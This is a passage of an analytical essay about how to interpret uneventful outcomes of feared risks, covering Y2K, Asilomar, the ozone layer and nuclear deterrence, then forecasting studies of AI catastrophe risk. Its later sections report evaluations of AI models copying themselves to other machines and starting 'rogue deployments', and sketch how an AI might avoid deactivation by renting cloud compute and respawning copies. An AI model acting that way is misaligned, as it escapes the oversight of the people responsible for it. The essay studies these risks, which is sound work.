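Early programmers usually left the century out of dates, because storage was expensive and few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. In 1999, such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99, which gives 49. In 2000, it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. As the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) explains in *New Initials, Old Issues*, a system might then keep working, fill a database with wrong figures or stop, and it was nearly impossible to predict which. The same fault affected embedded systems, the chips inside elevators, factory controllers and medical equipment. The most frightening predictions relied on these chips, because there were billions of them and many could not be repaired without replacing the equipment.

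Y2K failures began long before 2000. The software engineer Martyn Thomas collected many of them in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He had led international Y2K work at the consulting firm Deloitte, so he was not a neutral observer, but his examples are specific. In 1992, a 104-year-old woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". An insurer sent renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. In the last days of 1999, British card machines that checked dates four working days ahead began rejecting cards, and retailers said they had lost $5 million in sales.

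Engineers could also set a system's clock forward to see what would go wrong. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. In Sweden, the same test made a nuclear plant's computers shut down the reactor. Britain's defense ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a programmer's post about Thomas's lecture, points out that it was unusual for the owner of a system to be able to see in advance what would happen if nobody fixed it.

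Estimates of worldwide spending on Y2K range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas admits that the evidence for them is poor. The United States spent about $100 billion and Australia about A$12 billion.

Most of the failures in January 2000 were trivial. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film that was apparently 100 years overdue. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. The worst failure, which took longer to notice, was in software used in nine British hospitals. It had begun to miscalculate mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down syndrome.

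### The case that the world overreacted

The economist John Quiggin was a skeptic before the outcome was known, arguing in the Australian press in 1999 that the Y2K bug might never cause trouble. He and a few others, whom their critics called Pollyannas, wanted engineers to check the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and leave the rest until something broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent on the bug was wasted.

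His best evidence comes from people who did little to prepare. Italy's Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head thought only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments made plans to withdraw embassy staff from unprepared countries. Nothing serious happened in those countries, or in the schools and small businesses that had ignored the problem. An article in The Conversation that defends the repairs lists South Korea and Russia among the countries that got away with doing little.

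By late 1999 both camps expected large organizations in English-speaking countries to cope, so a quiet night in London or Sydney was little evidence for either side. Italy, Russia and small firms are a better test, because many officials expected real trouble there and the skeptics didn't. The skeptics were right, but so was the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations to coordinate the repairs, which had been predicting few serious disruptions since September 1999.

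Quiggin's other main argument is that people could have predicted the outcome from what happened in 1999. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, and many programs had to handle dates months ahead. The consultants Gartner estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even with no further repairs.

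That claim is slightly too strong. If critical failures occur independently and we should have expected three in 1999, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none, and an expected three in 1999 would imply five or six in 2000. The absence of critical failures in 1999 was strong evidence against hundreds of them, but it couldn't rule out a handful. Because it came after years of repairs, it is better evidence about whether the work could have stopped in mid-1999 than about whether anyone should have started it.

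Thomas drew much the same conclusion from the same evidence. Twenty years after Y2K, he told Columbia Engineering that he had become fairly confident because failures were not mounting as the date approached. He still stockpiled dried food and filled his baths with water.

Three weeks before 1 January 2000, the computer scientist Ross Anderson published a third kind of evidence in *The Millennium Bug* (1999). In 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5% and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20%. He had also seen that British companies were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing, and concluded that they couldn't both be right. He then examined the returns from a survey of Cambridge University, whose departments and colleges run laboratories, treat patients,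 and feed and house students. He reported that none of the bugs found would have seriously harmed the university's operations, even if staff had ignored them until January. If an electronic entry system failed, for instance, someone could fit a metal lock in half an hour.

Anderson bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well in 1996, partly in case the bug caused chaos. By December 1999 the well had broken, and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.

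### The reply

Those who did nothing to prepare may still have been protected by other people's repairs. Software makers sent patches worldwide, so a small firm in Seoul or Milan that installed an ordinary update could get a repair it hadn't asked for. Anderson found that some systems at Cambridge, including expensive medical scanners, would have failed if their makers had not supplied patches in time.

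Late starters also paid less. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of business software, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. But it fell to a few cents because programmers wrote tools that automated most of the work. A country that began in 1999 could therefore make its repairs cheaply and within months, while the United States had taken years.

Italy also did some Y2K preparation. It spent about $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. (The Cooperation Center used telephone lines as a rough guide to how many computer systems a country had.) Bulgaria, at $2 per line, comes much closer to having done nothing.

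Quiggin anticipated the argument about borrowed repairs. He noted that the public had heard someone must check vast numbers of individual devices, and a patch written in California could not have checked an elevator in Naples. He also asked why Australia didn't borrow too, if borrowing worked. This second point is weaker than it looks, because somebody had to write the patches and the countries could not all wait for one another. But it does suggest that many organizations paid to repeat work others had already done.

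The warners' own figures for embedded systems fell sharply. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, noted that projections in late 1998 and early 1999 had put the failure rate of embedded chips at 2–3%. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The committee still judged the whole effort justified because, on the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999, the consequences of inaction looked too dire. That reasoning defends the decision to do the work, and it could be correct even if much of the work later proved unnecessary.

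The committee also suspected that people had hidden failures. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had found some in several of them. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people abroad were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. No doubt some were, but a company can usually keep a failure secret only if it fixes it quickly, as the Pollyannas had recommended.

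Both sides accepted that the faults existed but disagreed about what would have happened if people had fixed them only after they caused failures. Waiting would probably have done little harm in the case of a door lock or a payroll, as long as only a few systems broke at once. Thomas thought Y2K was special because it could make many unrelated systems fail together, leaving too few people to fix them. Quiggin expected the failures to be spread over many months. Thomas later conceded that systems had been less dependent on one another than people feared, and that suppliers, headline seekers and others had exaggerated the threat to some extent.

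Waiting can be expensive where machinery is involved. Thomas cites an aluminum plant whose control software could not handle the 366th day of 1996. It shut down on 31 December, damaging equipment and delaying production. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard what had happened, overrode the system by hand and saved millions of dollars. This was a leap-year fault, so it isn't evidence of how common Y2K faults were, but it is the closest thing in the record to a controlled experiment because only one of the two plants had warning.

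The evidence points to different answers for different systems. Banks, card networks and hospital laboratories had faults that would have hurt people, and repairs prevented much of the harm. Most small firms, and almost all embedded chips, were never in much danger. Civilization was probably never likely to collapse. No one knows how much of the $300 billion to $500 billion spent was wasted.

### "Vindication, but no credit"

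A quarter of a century later, Quiggin, in *Y2K*, predicted that the question would never be resolved, mainly because hardly anyone had tried to resolve it. After spending A$12 billion, Australia produced a self-congratulatory 17-page report that didn't try to compare costs and benefits. The United States produced about 30 pages, mostly on what the president's Y2K council had done. Quiggin thinks a small local council would have been ashamed to account for a year's work in so little detail.

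He attributes this to incentives. Managers who ordered full repairs were safe whatever happened, because they could always credit the repairs for a quiet outcome. Waiting would save the organization some money, but the manager would take the blame, and perhaps be sued, if anything broke. Lawsuits were a bigger threat in English-speaking countries, which may be why those countries spent so heavily. After the date passed, nobody who had approved the spending had any reason to ask whether it was necessary.

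Some researchers tried to measure the results. *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology* found that the market value of large American companies rose, on average, with their Y2K spending. It attributes this to new systems that helped them do business online. The finding is a good argument against calling the money wasted, but it doesn't show how much disruption the spending prevented.

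The engineers remember Y2K differently. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, said the risk "was not at all hype" and that a lot of invisible work had averted serious trouble. Peter de Jager, the programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" brought the problem to wide attention, doubted companies had spent billions because of one scary essay. He said they had checked their systems hoping to prove him an idiot and found he was right. But Rob England, who had promoted Y2K work for a software vendor, thought people had overspent, though he added that this was easy to say with hindsight.

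*Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in Communications of the ACM, guessed that 99% of the repair money was well spent, because money spent on fixing a fault can hardly be wasted. This doesn't address Quiggin's question of whether the fault would have mattered if someone had fixed it later. The engineers know very well what was broken, but their accounts are less useful for judging what would have happened without their work, because they spent the decade inside the organizations that did the repairs.

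Quiggin compares the result to *Rashomon*, the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Programmers in large organizations remember a huge effort that worked. Owners of small businesses remember one more worry, which they ignored until something broke. Most people remember a false alarm. He writes that there was "vindication, but no credit" for those who correctly predicted few critical problems anywhere.

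Quiggin has a point, but the skeptics were only partly vindicated. They were right about the places that did little, and had said so in print beforehand. But Quiggin wanted vigorous repairs to critical systems, so the uneventful night can't show that those repairs were unnecessary.

Loeb, writing about AI in May 2026, takes the engineers' side and calls Y2K a challenge successfully met. He doesn't address the comparison with Italy, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He focuses on how the fault became so common. American technical standards published in 1968 and 1971 allowed programmers to leave out the century to save money, and the computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" as early as 1971. Loeb asks which harmless-looking AI standards being adopted now could cause trouble in thirty years, as banks, telephone networks and oil companies come to depend on AI. A danger of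 that kind could surface long after everyone had agreed that the transition was uneventful.

### Asilomar and the loosening of the rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

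They agreed to match the precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work needed sealed rooms, or strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976.

The feared epidemics never came, and biologists also tested the danger directly. Researchers put the DNA of a virus that infects mice into weakened *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. Other work showed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Regulators began to relax the guidelines in 1978 and had removed most of the restrictions on routine experiments by the early 1980s.

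Loosening the rules produced more evidence. If only strict containment had been preventing disaster, accidents should have become more common as laboratories relaxed it. The number of experiments grew enormously, and no epidemic followed. The risk of routine gene splicing, even without precautions, was therefore almost certainly small. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a pause and soon regretted it.

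That doesn't make the pause foolish. In 1974 nobody had done the tests, and finding out was worth a delay of a year or two. The result also applies only to what biologists tested, so it is no reason to worry less about someone deliberately making a dangerous virus spread more easily.

Precautions can sometimes be removed in steps, starting where an error would do the least harm, while someone monitors the results. This wasn't possible with Y2K because it had a fixed deadline. Removing precautions this way would also be dangerous if the first accident could be irreversible.

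### The ozone layer and the damage avoided

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up there and break apart, releasing chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

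ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can start again. A single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it.

Manufacturers called the theory unproven, which was fair at first. But chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory, without waiting to see whether people got cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. No model had predicted this, because they all left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds that turn chlorine into its destructive forms. In September 1987 measurements from a research aircraft flown into the thinning region showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, rose. That same month governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and they later tightened it into a near-total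 ban.

Because the mechanism is known, researchers can estimate what would have happened without the treaty. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Paul Newman and colleagues, 2009) modeled a world in which production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost about two thirds of its ozone, and the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled at middle latitudes in summer.

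The 3% is a guess about industry, and a skeptic could fairly choose a lower figure, since American consumers had begun to avoid spray cans in the 1970s, before any treaty. But a lower figure would mainly delay the damage. To argue that the danger was never real, the skeptic would have to reject chemistry measured in laboratories and in the atmosphere. Monitoring stations have since recorded a slow fall in chlorine and early signs of recovery over Antarctica. In this case the people who gave the warning can show that they prevented damage, and very few people now call the treaty an overreaction.

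### Nuclear war and the argument that never ended

Since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, countries with nuclear weapons have confronted each other many times without using them in war. Some scholars credit deterrence, saying that leaders held back because they expected to be destroyed in return. Others think the risk was always small. Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant, because the memory of the Second World War was enough to put the great powers off another. A third group thinks we were lucky to avoid nuclear war.

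The length of the peace can't settle this dispute. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% a year throughout, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would be only about 2%, so we can mostly rule out that figure. At 1% a year it would be 46%, and at 0.1% a year 93%. The last two estimates of the yearly risk differ tenfold, but 77 years of peace is only twice as likely under the lower one. Even if everyone agreed on the yearly risk, they could still disagree about whether deterrence had lowered it.

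Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, ought to help settle the dispute. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the submarine's captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

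People who credit luck think that a different person might have ended civilization on either occasion. People who think the risk was small reply that both men behaved sensibly, as most trained officers would, and that their superiors might have stopped the process anyway. Even people in the room disagreed about the risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later suggested that the risk of nuclear escalation may have been as high as one in 100. Much of the evidence also stayed secret for decades. The torpedo story became widely known only in 2002, long after most people had made up their minds.

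An AI transition could resemble any of these cases. It may have no untreated comparison group, and people would then rely more on the other kinds of evidence in the table.

| Case | Known mechanism | Untreated comparison group | Records of faults found | Evaluation planned in advance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Yes. Engineers could read the code or set a clock forward | Partial. Some countries and firms did little but received others' patches | Many, but scattered, and companies had reasons to hide failures | No official comparison of costs and benefits in Australia or the US | Real faults, but no agreement on how much of the spending was needed |
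| Gene splicing after Asilomar | Unclear at first; experiments filled the gap | Partial. Later laboratories did similar work under looser rules | Tests of whether altered bacteria could survive or infect | Yes. Researchers tested the risks and regulators revised the rules | Routine work carried little risk |
| Ozone layer | Yes. Scientists measured it in laboratories and in the atmosphere | None, but models can stand in for one | Decades of ozone and chlorine measurements | Yes. The treaty requires regular scientific reviews | The danger was real and the precautions worked |
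| Nuclear war | Disputed, because it depends on leaders' decisions | None | Near misses, many of them secret for decades | None | Still open |

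## Predictions that can tell the explanations apart beforehand

Governments paid for Y2K repairs without agreeing on what evidence would show the repairs were needed, and afterwards each side interpreted the record to support its own view. People who disagree about AI can still do better by writing down predictions now and agreeing on what each outcome would mean.

A prediction helps only if the rival explanations give it different probabilities even when the transition ends quietly. "AI will transform medicine" fails this test because it could come true under any of them. "AI will kill ten million people" fails for another reason. Warners think it more probable than skeptics do, but in a quiet transition it comes out false for everyone, so it can't show why the transition was quiet. The predictions in this table do better:

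| Prediction | Risk was small | Safety work prevented a catastrophe | Ordinary precautions prevented one | The world was lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly safeguarded systems behave well when the stakes are high | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Serious failures cluster where precautions are missing | Unlikely, because serious failures are rare everywhere | Likely, where safety work is missing | Likely, where product testing and security are missing | Less likely, because careful developers have them too |
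| Serious failures get past every precaution and end harmlessly by chance | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Tests designed to prevent catastrophe catch dangers that product testing missed | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Possible |

The results of predictions like these can be much stronger evidence than the quiet outcome. In the invented example, an observer who began undecided between L and H moved only five points after a quiet transition, to 55% for L, the low-risk explanation. Suppose the observer also learns how lightly safeguarded systems behaved when they could have done great harm. If the chance of good behavior was 90% under L and 30% under H, good behavior would raise L from 55% to 79%, and bad behavior would lower it to 15%.

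The third prediction can separate prevention from luck. Of the 179 quiet worlds in the example, 99 had a small risk, 60 were saved by precautions, and 20 were lucky. Suppose a serious failure gets past every precaution and dies out by chance in 1 of the 99, 6 of the 60 and 12 of the 20. An observer who learns of such an escape must be in one of those 19 worlds, so the probability of luck rises from 11% to 63%. An observer who hears of no escape should lower it from 11% to 5%, but only if they would have heard of any that happened. News of an escape can take a long time to come out, as it did with the Soviet submarine's nuclear torpedo, which stayed secret for forty years.

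Both sides also need to settle early what makes a failure serious, which systems count as lightly safeguarded, and who will judge. The second prediction needs the most care because companies may protect their most dangerous models best. A fair version would compare similar models with different amounts of protection.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven warners

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, paid skeptics and warners to look for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. The exercise produced the warners' forecast of 20% and the skeptics' forecast of 0.12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the method an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents design the test together.

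There were 22 participants, 11 on each side. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists. The warners were all specialists, and most came through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, or through the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median warner 31. Every two weeks, a skeptic and a warner met on a video call, summarized each other's views and tried to think of cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change what they believed about the larger dispute.

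Both groups' forecasts barely changed. The warners' median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The skeptics had little to do with the warners' drop. Of the six warners who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring.

When the organizers asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had written, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories deserve little weight without real examples. The warners argued that humanity would survive only if many things went right, and that nobody knew how to solve alignment.

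The two groups were closer on the distant future. The median warner gave a 40% chance, and the median skeptic a 30% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. The median warner expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Many of these skeptics evidently saw AI as a risk whose worst effects were centuries away, and a quiet century would not test that belief.

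The exercise also used a narrow definition of catastrophe, which covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive would not have qualified, though the transition would clearly not have been uneventful.

### The crux about replication and shutdown

The participants made quick forecasts on 33 possible cruxes, nearly all with answers due by 2030, and spent about an hour each on four questions. They estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would then consider the risk by 2100. From these figures, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning each answer would narrow the disagreement on average.

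Some popular questions turned out to be useless because the median member of each group would not change their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% or more from 2023 to 2030, or if the US government began requiring companies to test AI before release.

The best question was whether a group that tests AI systems, such as the nonprofit METR (then called ARC Evals), would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could devise effective ways to copy itself without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median warner gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%.

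A "yes" would raise the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. These skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but were willing to learn from a demonstration. One of them disagreed, noting that the AI might barely have the three abilities and might not want to hurt anyone, and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

The warners were less united about how they would react to a "yes". Some would worry more, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner than they had expected. Others would worry less, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time. The median warner's estimate would stay at 25% after a "yes" and fall to about 23% after a "no", since AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. The median skeptic expected a "no", and would stay at 0.1% after one.

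Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from warners lowering their estimates after a "no". In the pair of participants that Rosenberg and colleagues use as their typical case, the warner was at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% after a "yes" or 19.4% after a "no", while the skeptic would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap between them, initially 22.7 percentage points, would grow to about 30 after a "yes" or shrink to about 19 after a "no". On average, it would shrink to about 21.5 points, a reduction of roughly 5%.

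### Where the evidence stands in 2026

AI can already copy itself in easy conditions. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* says that in May 2026 the research group Palisade reported that models had copied themselves to other machines without human help. In October, Anthropic tested whether small models could find poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reported that small models could manage the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, an open model, and stronger models completed it, but only after the researchers had removed some of the security. Anthropic thought small models might be able to do it unaided within months.

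The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute had found a similar pattern in 2025. Several of the skills needed for replication were improving, but only in controlled and simplified settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, concluded that when models showed the abilities needed to escape human control, they usually failed in basic ways or people caught them.

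Avoiding shutdown is harder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the strongest models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR expected the robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

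By that standard the answer to the crux is still "no". But four years remain, and the skeptics' 1% looks much too low. METR's later work also suggests this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

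People could still disagree about what the wording means. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that "avoid being deactivated" could describe an easy task or a hard one. In the easy version, an AI rents computers from several cloud companies and starts a new copy whenever someone deletes an old one. In the hard version, it has to break into secure private computing centers and survive there, which would take a team of human engineers. A skeptic could accept a "yes" based on the easy version and reasonably see little reason to worry.

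METR isn't a wholly independent judge either. It needs the companies' cooperation to see their best models. It let them withdraw from the spring exercise without public notice, and it admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its conclusions. It did keep the right to publish without the companies' approval. Anyone relying on this crux should know in advance how much access the evaluators will have in 2030, because a "no" from evaluators who saw very little would be weak evidence.

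### Why one answer closes so little of the gap

A simpler invented example shows why even a good crux disappoints. Suppose a warner puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a skeptic puts it at 0.1%. They agree on a question and on the direction in which each answer should move them:

| | Now | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 20% | 26% | 14% |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.05% |
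| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 25.45 | 13.95 |
| Warner's figure divided by skeptic's | 200 | 47 | 280 |

In percentage points, a "no" narrows the gap between the skeptic and the warner, and a "yes" widens it. The ratio between their figures moves in the opposite direction, because a "yes" multiplies the skeptic's figure by 5.5 and the warner's by only 1.3. People who want to claim that an answer brought the sides together, or drove them apart, can usually find a measure that supports the claim.

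These forecasts also determine how likely each person must think a "yes" is. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the warner's 26% and 14% must average to the original 20%, which requires a 50% chance of a "yes". The skeptic's figures require a 10% chance.

Neither person expects their own estimate to move on average, so each expects the gap to close only as far as the other's estimate moves toward theirs. The warner expects the skeptic to rise to an average of 0.3%, which closes 0.2 points of the 19.9-point gap. The skeptic expects the warner to fall to an average of 15.2%, which closes 4.8 points. Rosenberg and colleagues compromise by combining the two estimates of the chance of a "yes". Here that gives 25% and closes about 3 points, or 15% of the gap. The real participants' best question closed less of their gap, partly because most of them would have moved less than these two.

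People whose estimates start near zero should expect them to change very little. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that alone would bring the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but they agree that extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Once they learn whether it happened, their disagreement almost disappears. The Forecasting Research Institute doubts that people who disagree strongly will find such a question, because if one existed they would already disagree less. That may be slightly too pessimistic, but Alice and Bob are unusual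 in agreeing about what the answer would mean.

The participants mostly disagreed about that too. If three of five prominent alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median warner's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The skeptics cared more about whether superforecasters changed their minds, so each side gave more weight to people who reasoned as it did.

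People also may not know how they would react. One question was whether AI would kill people in two separate events by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median warner said this would raise the risk to 37%. When the warners spent about an hour on the question, their median was 17%, lower than if the events didn't happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Perhaps, with more time, some of them remembered that such disasters would frighten governments into acting. Whatever the reason, a warner who writes down a reaction in advance should explain the reasoning as well as give a number.

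### Looking for better questions

The Institute's next study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find more informative questions. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would substantially change that estimate. Some of these events were plausible only if an earlier one on the list had happened. The result is a branching diagram, or conditional tree, in which each branch has its own estimate of the risk.

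The researchers turned these events into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters to judge how much each answer would change their views. They compared some of these questions with the AI questions that attracted the most forecasters on two popular websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions were more often about how fast AI would advance and less often about the harm it might do.

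Despite their ninefold advantage, the interview questions were still not very informative. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question as a percentage of the information gained from being told outright whether AI would cause extinction. The best interview question scored 6.3%, and the best popular one scored 0.28%. These figures are rough because there were only eight judges.

The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. Although it is useful for predicting extinction, it would do little to explain an uneventful transition, because the answer would almost certainly be "no" whichever explanation is true. Others on the list would be more useful for that. One asks whether developers will, by 2050, have to disable or destroy an AI that cost more than $5 million because it hacked into systems, gathered resources or manipulated people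 to gain power. This could happen several times even in a transition that ends well. If it did, it would be harder to claim that the danger was always small, and investigators could examine what had stopped each system.

### Who has been more accurate so far

If the two sides can't agree on what would settle the dispute, one alternative is to trust whichever has the better record. The Institute could check those records using a larger tournament it ran in 2022, before the adversarial collaboration, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known.

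Both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, on which language models had done better than most people expected, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, the specialists had given these four results a 25% chance and the superforecasters about 10%. For the Olympiad result alone, they had given 8.6% and 2.3%.

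Overall, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The specialists did better on AI but worse on climate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists also expected a steeper fall in the price of green hydrogen, and were further from the truth. A general tendency to expect rapid change would explain both their success with AI and their failure with climate technology. If that is the explanation, their better AI forecasts are only weak evidence that they understood AI better.

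Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules work well for both. The rules would be much less help in anticipating a sudden break with the past, which many warners expect.

The Institute also found no meaningful connection between how accurately forecasters answered these short-term questions and how worried they were about AI's long-term dangers. So far, the results give no reason to prefer either side's estimate of the risk, though a larger batch of answers due in 2030 may be more revealing.

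### Being right about capabilities

People often overlook that result in public arguments. In August 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that they had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but that the leading models were bunched together. In November 2026, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman took the opposite view in "Yes, you should panic about AI", arguing that the people who had warned about AI had been right.

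Sacks had a point about the summer of 2025, because a runaway leader would have been strong evidence for some warners' scenarios, and there wasn't one. But his evidence was about the pace of progress, not about whether AI could be controlled. A year later Amodei reported that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. By Sacks's reasoning, the doomers would then have gone from wrong to right without anyone learning whether AI could be controlled. Bregman's conclusion has the same problem as far as it rests on AI having become as powerful as people warned, because those who warn of catastrophe also claim that powerful AI will be hard to control and that people will fail to control it.

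The invented warner and skeptic show how much this matters. Suppose no catastrophe can happen without powerful AI. The warner gives powerful AI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes 20% overall. The skeptic's 0.1% could come from either of two opposite views:

| | Chance of powerful AI | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Overall risk |
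|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptic who doubts AI will be powerful | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Skeptic who thinks powerful AI will be safe | 80% | 0.125% | 0.1% |

If powerful AI arrives, the skeptic who doubted it would must raise their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The skeptic who expected it to arrive and be safe goes only from 0.1% to 0.125%, because its arrival doesn't contradict anything they argued against the warner. Progress in AI therefore seriously weakens the position of skeptics such as Pinker, who doubted that the technology would get this far, but barely affects the position of those who expected it to.

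Most of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration were closer to the second kind. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, compared with 88% for the warners. Yet the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by then differed about 167-fold.

Timing does matter to some of these skeptics, who expected a long delay between clever machines and machines that run the world. If the delay turns out to be short, they will have lost one reason for optimism. But the participants didn't think one impressive achievement would show that it was short. In 2023 the median warner gave a 10% chance, and the median skeptic 20%, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. A "yes" would have left the skeptic's estimate of the danger at about 0.1% and made the warner, if anything,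 slightly less worried. AI has since solved Navier-Stokes and other famous problems, but by the forecasters' own estimates this is almost no evidence about which side is right about the danger.

### Can arguments for doom fail?

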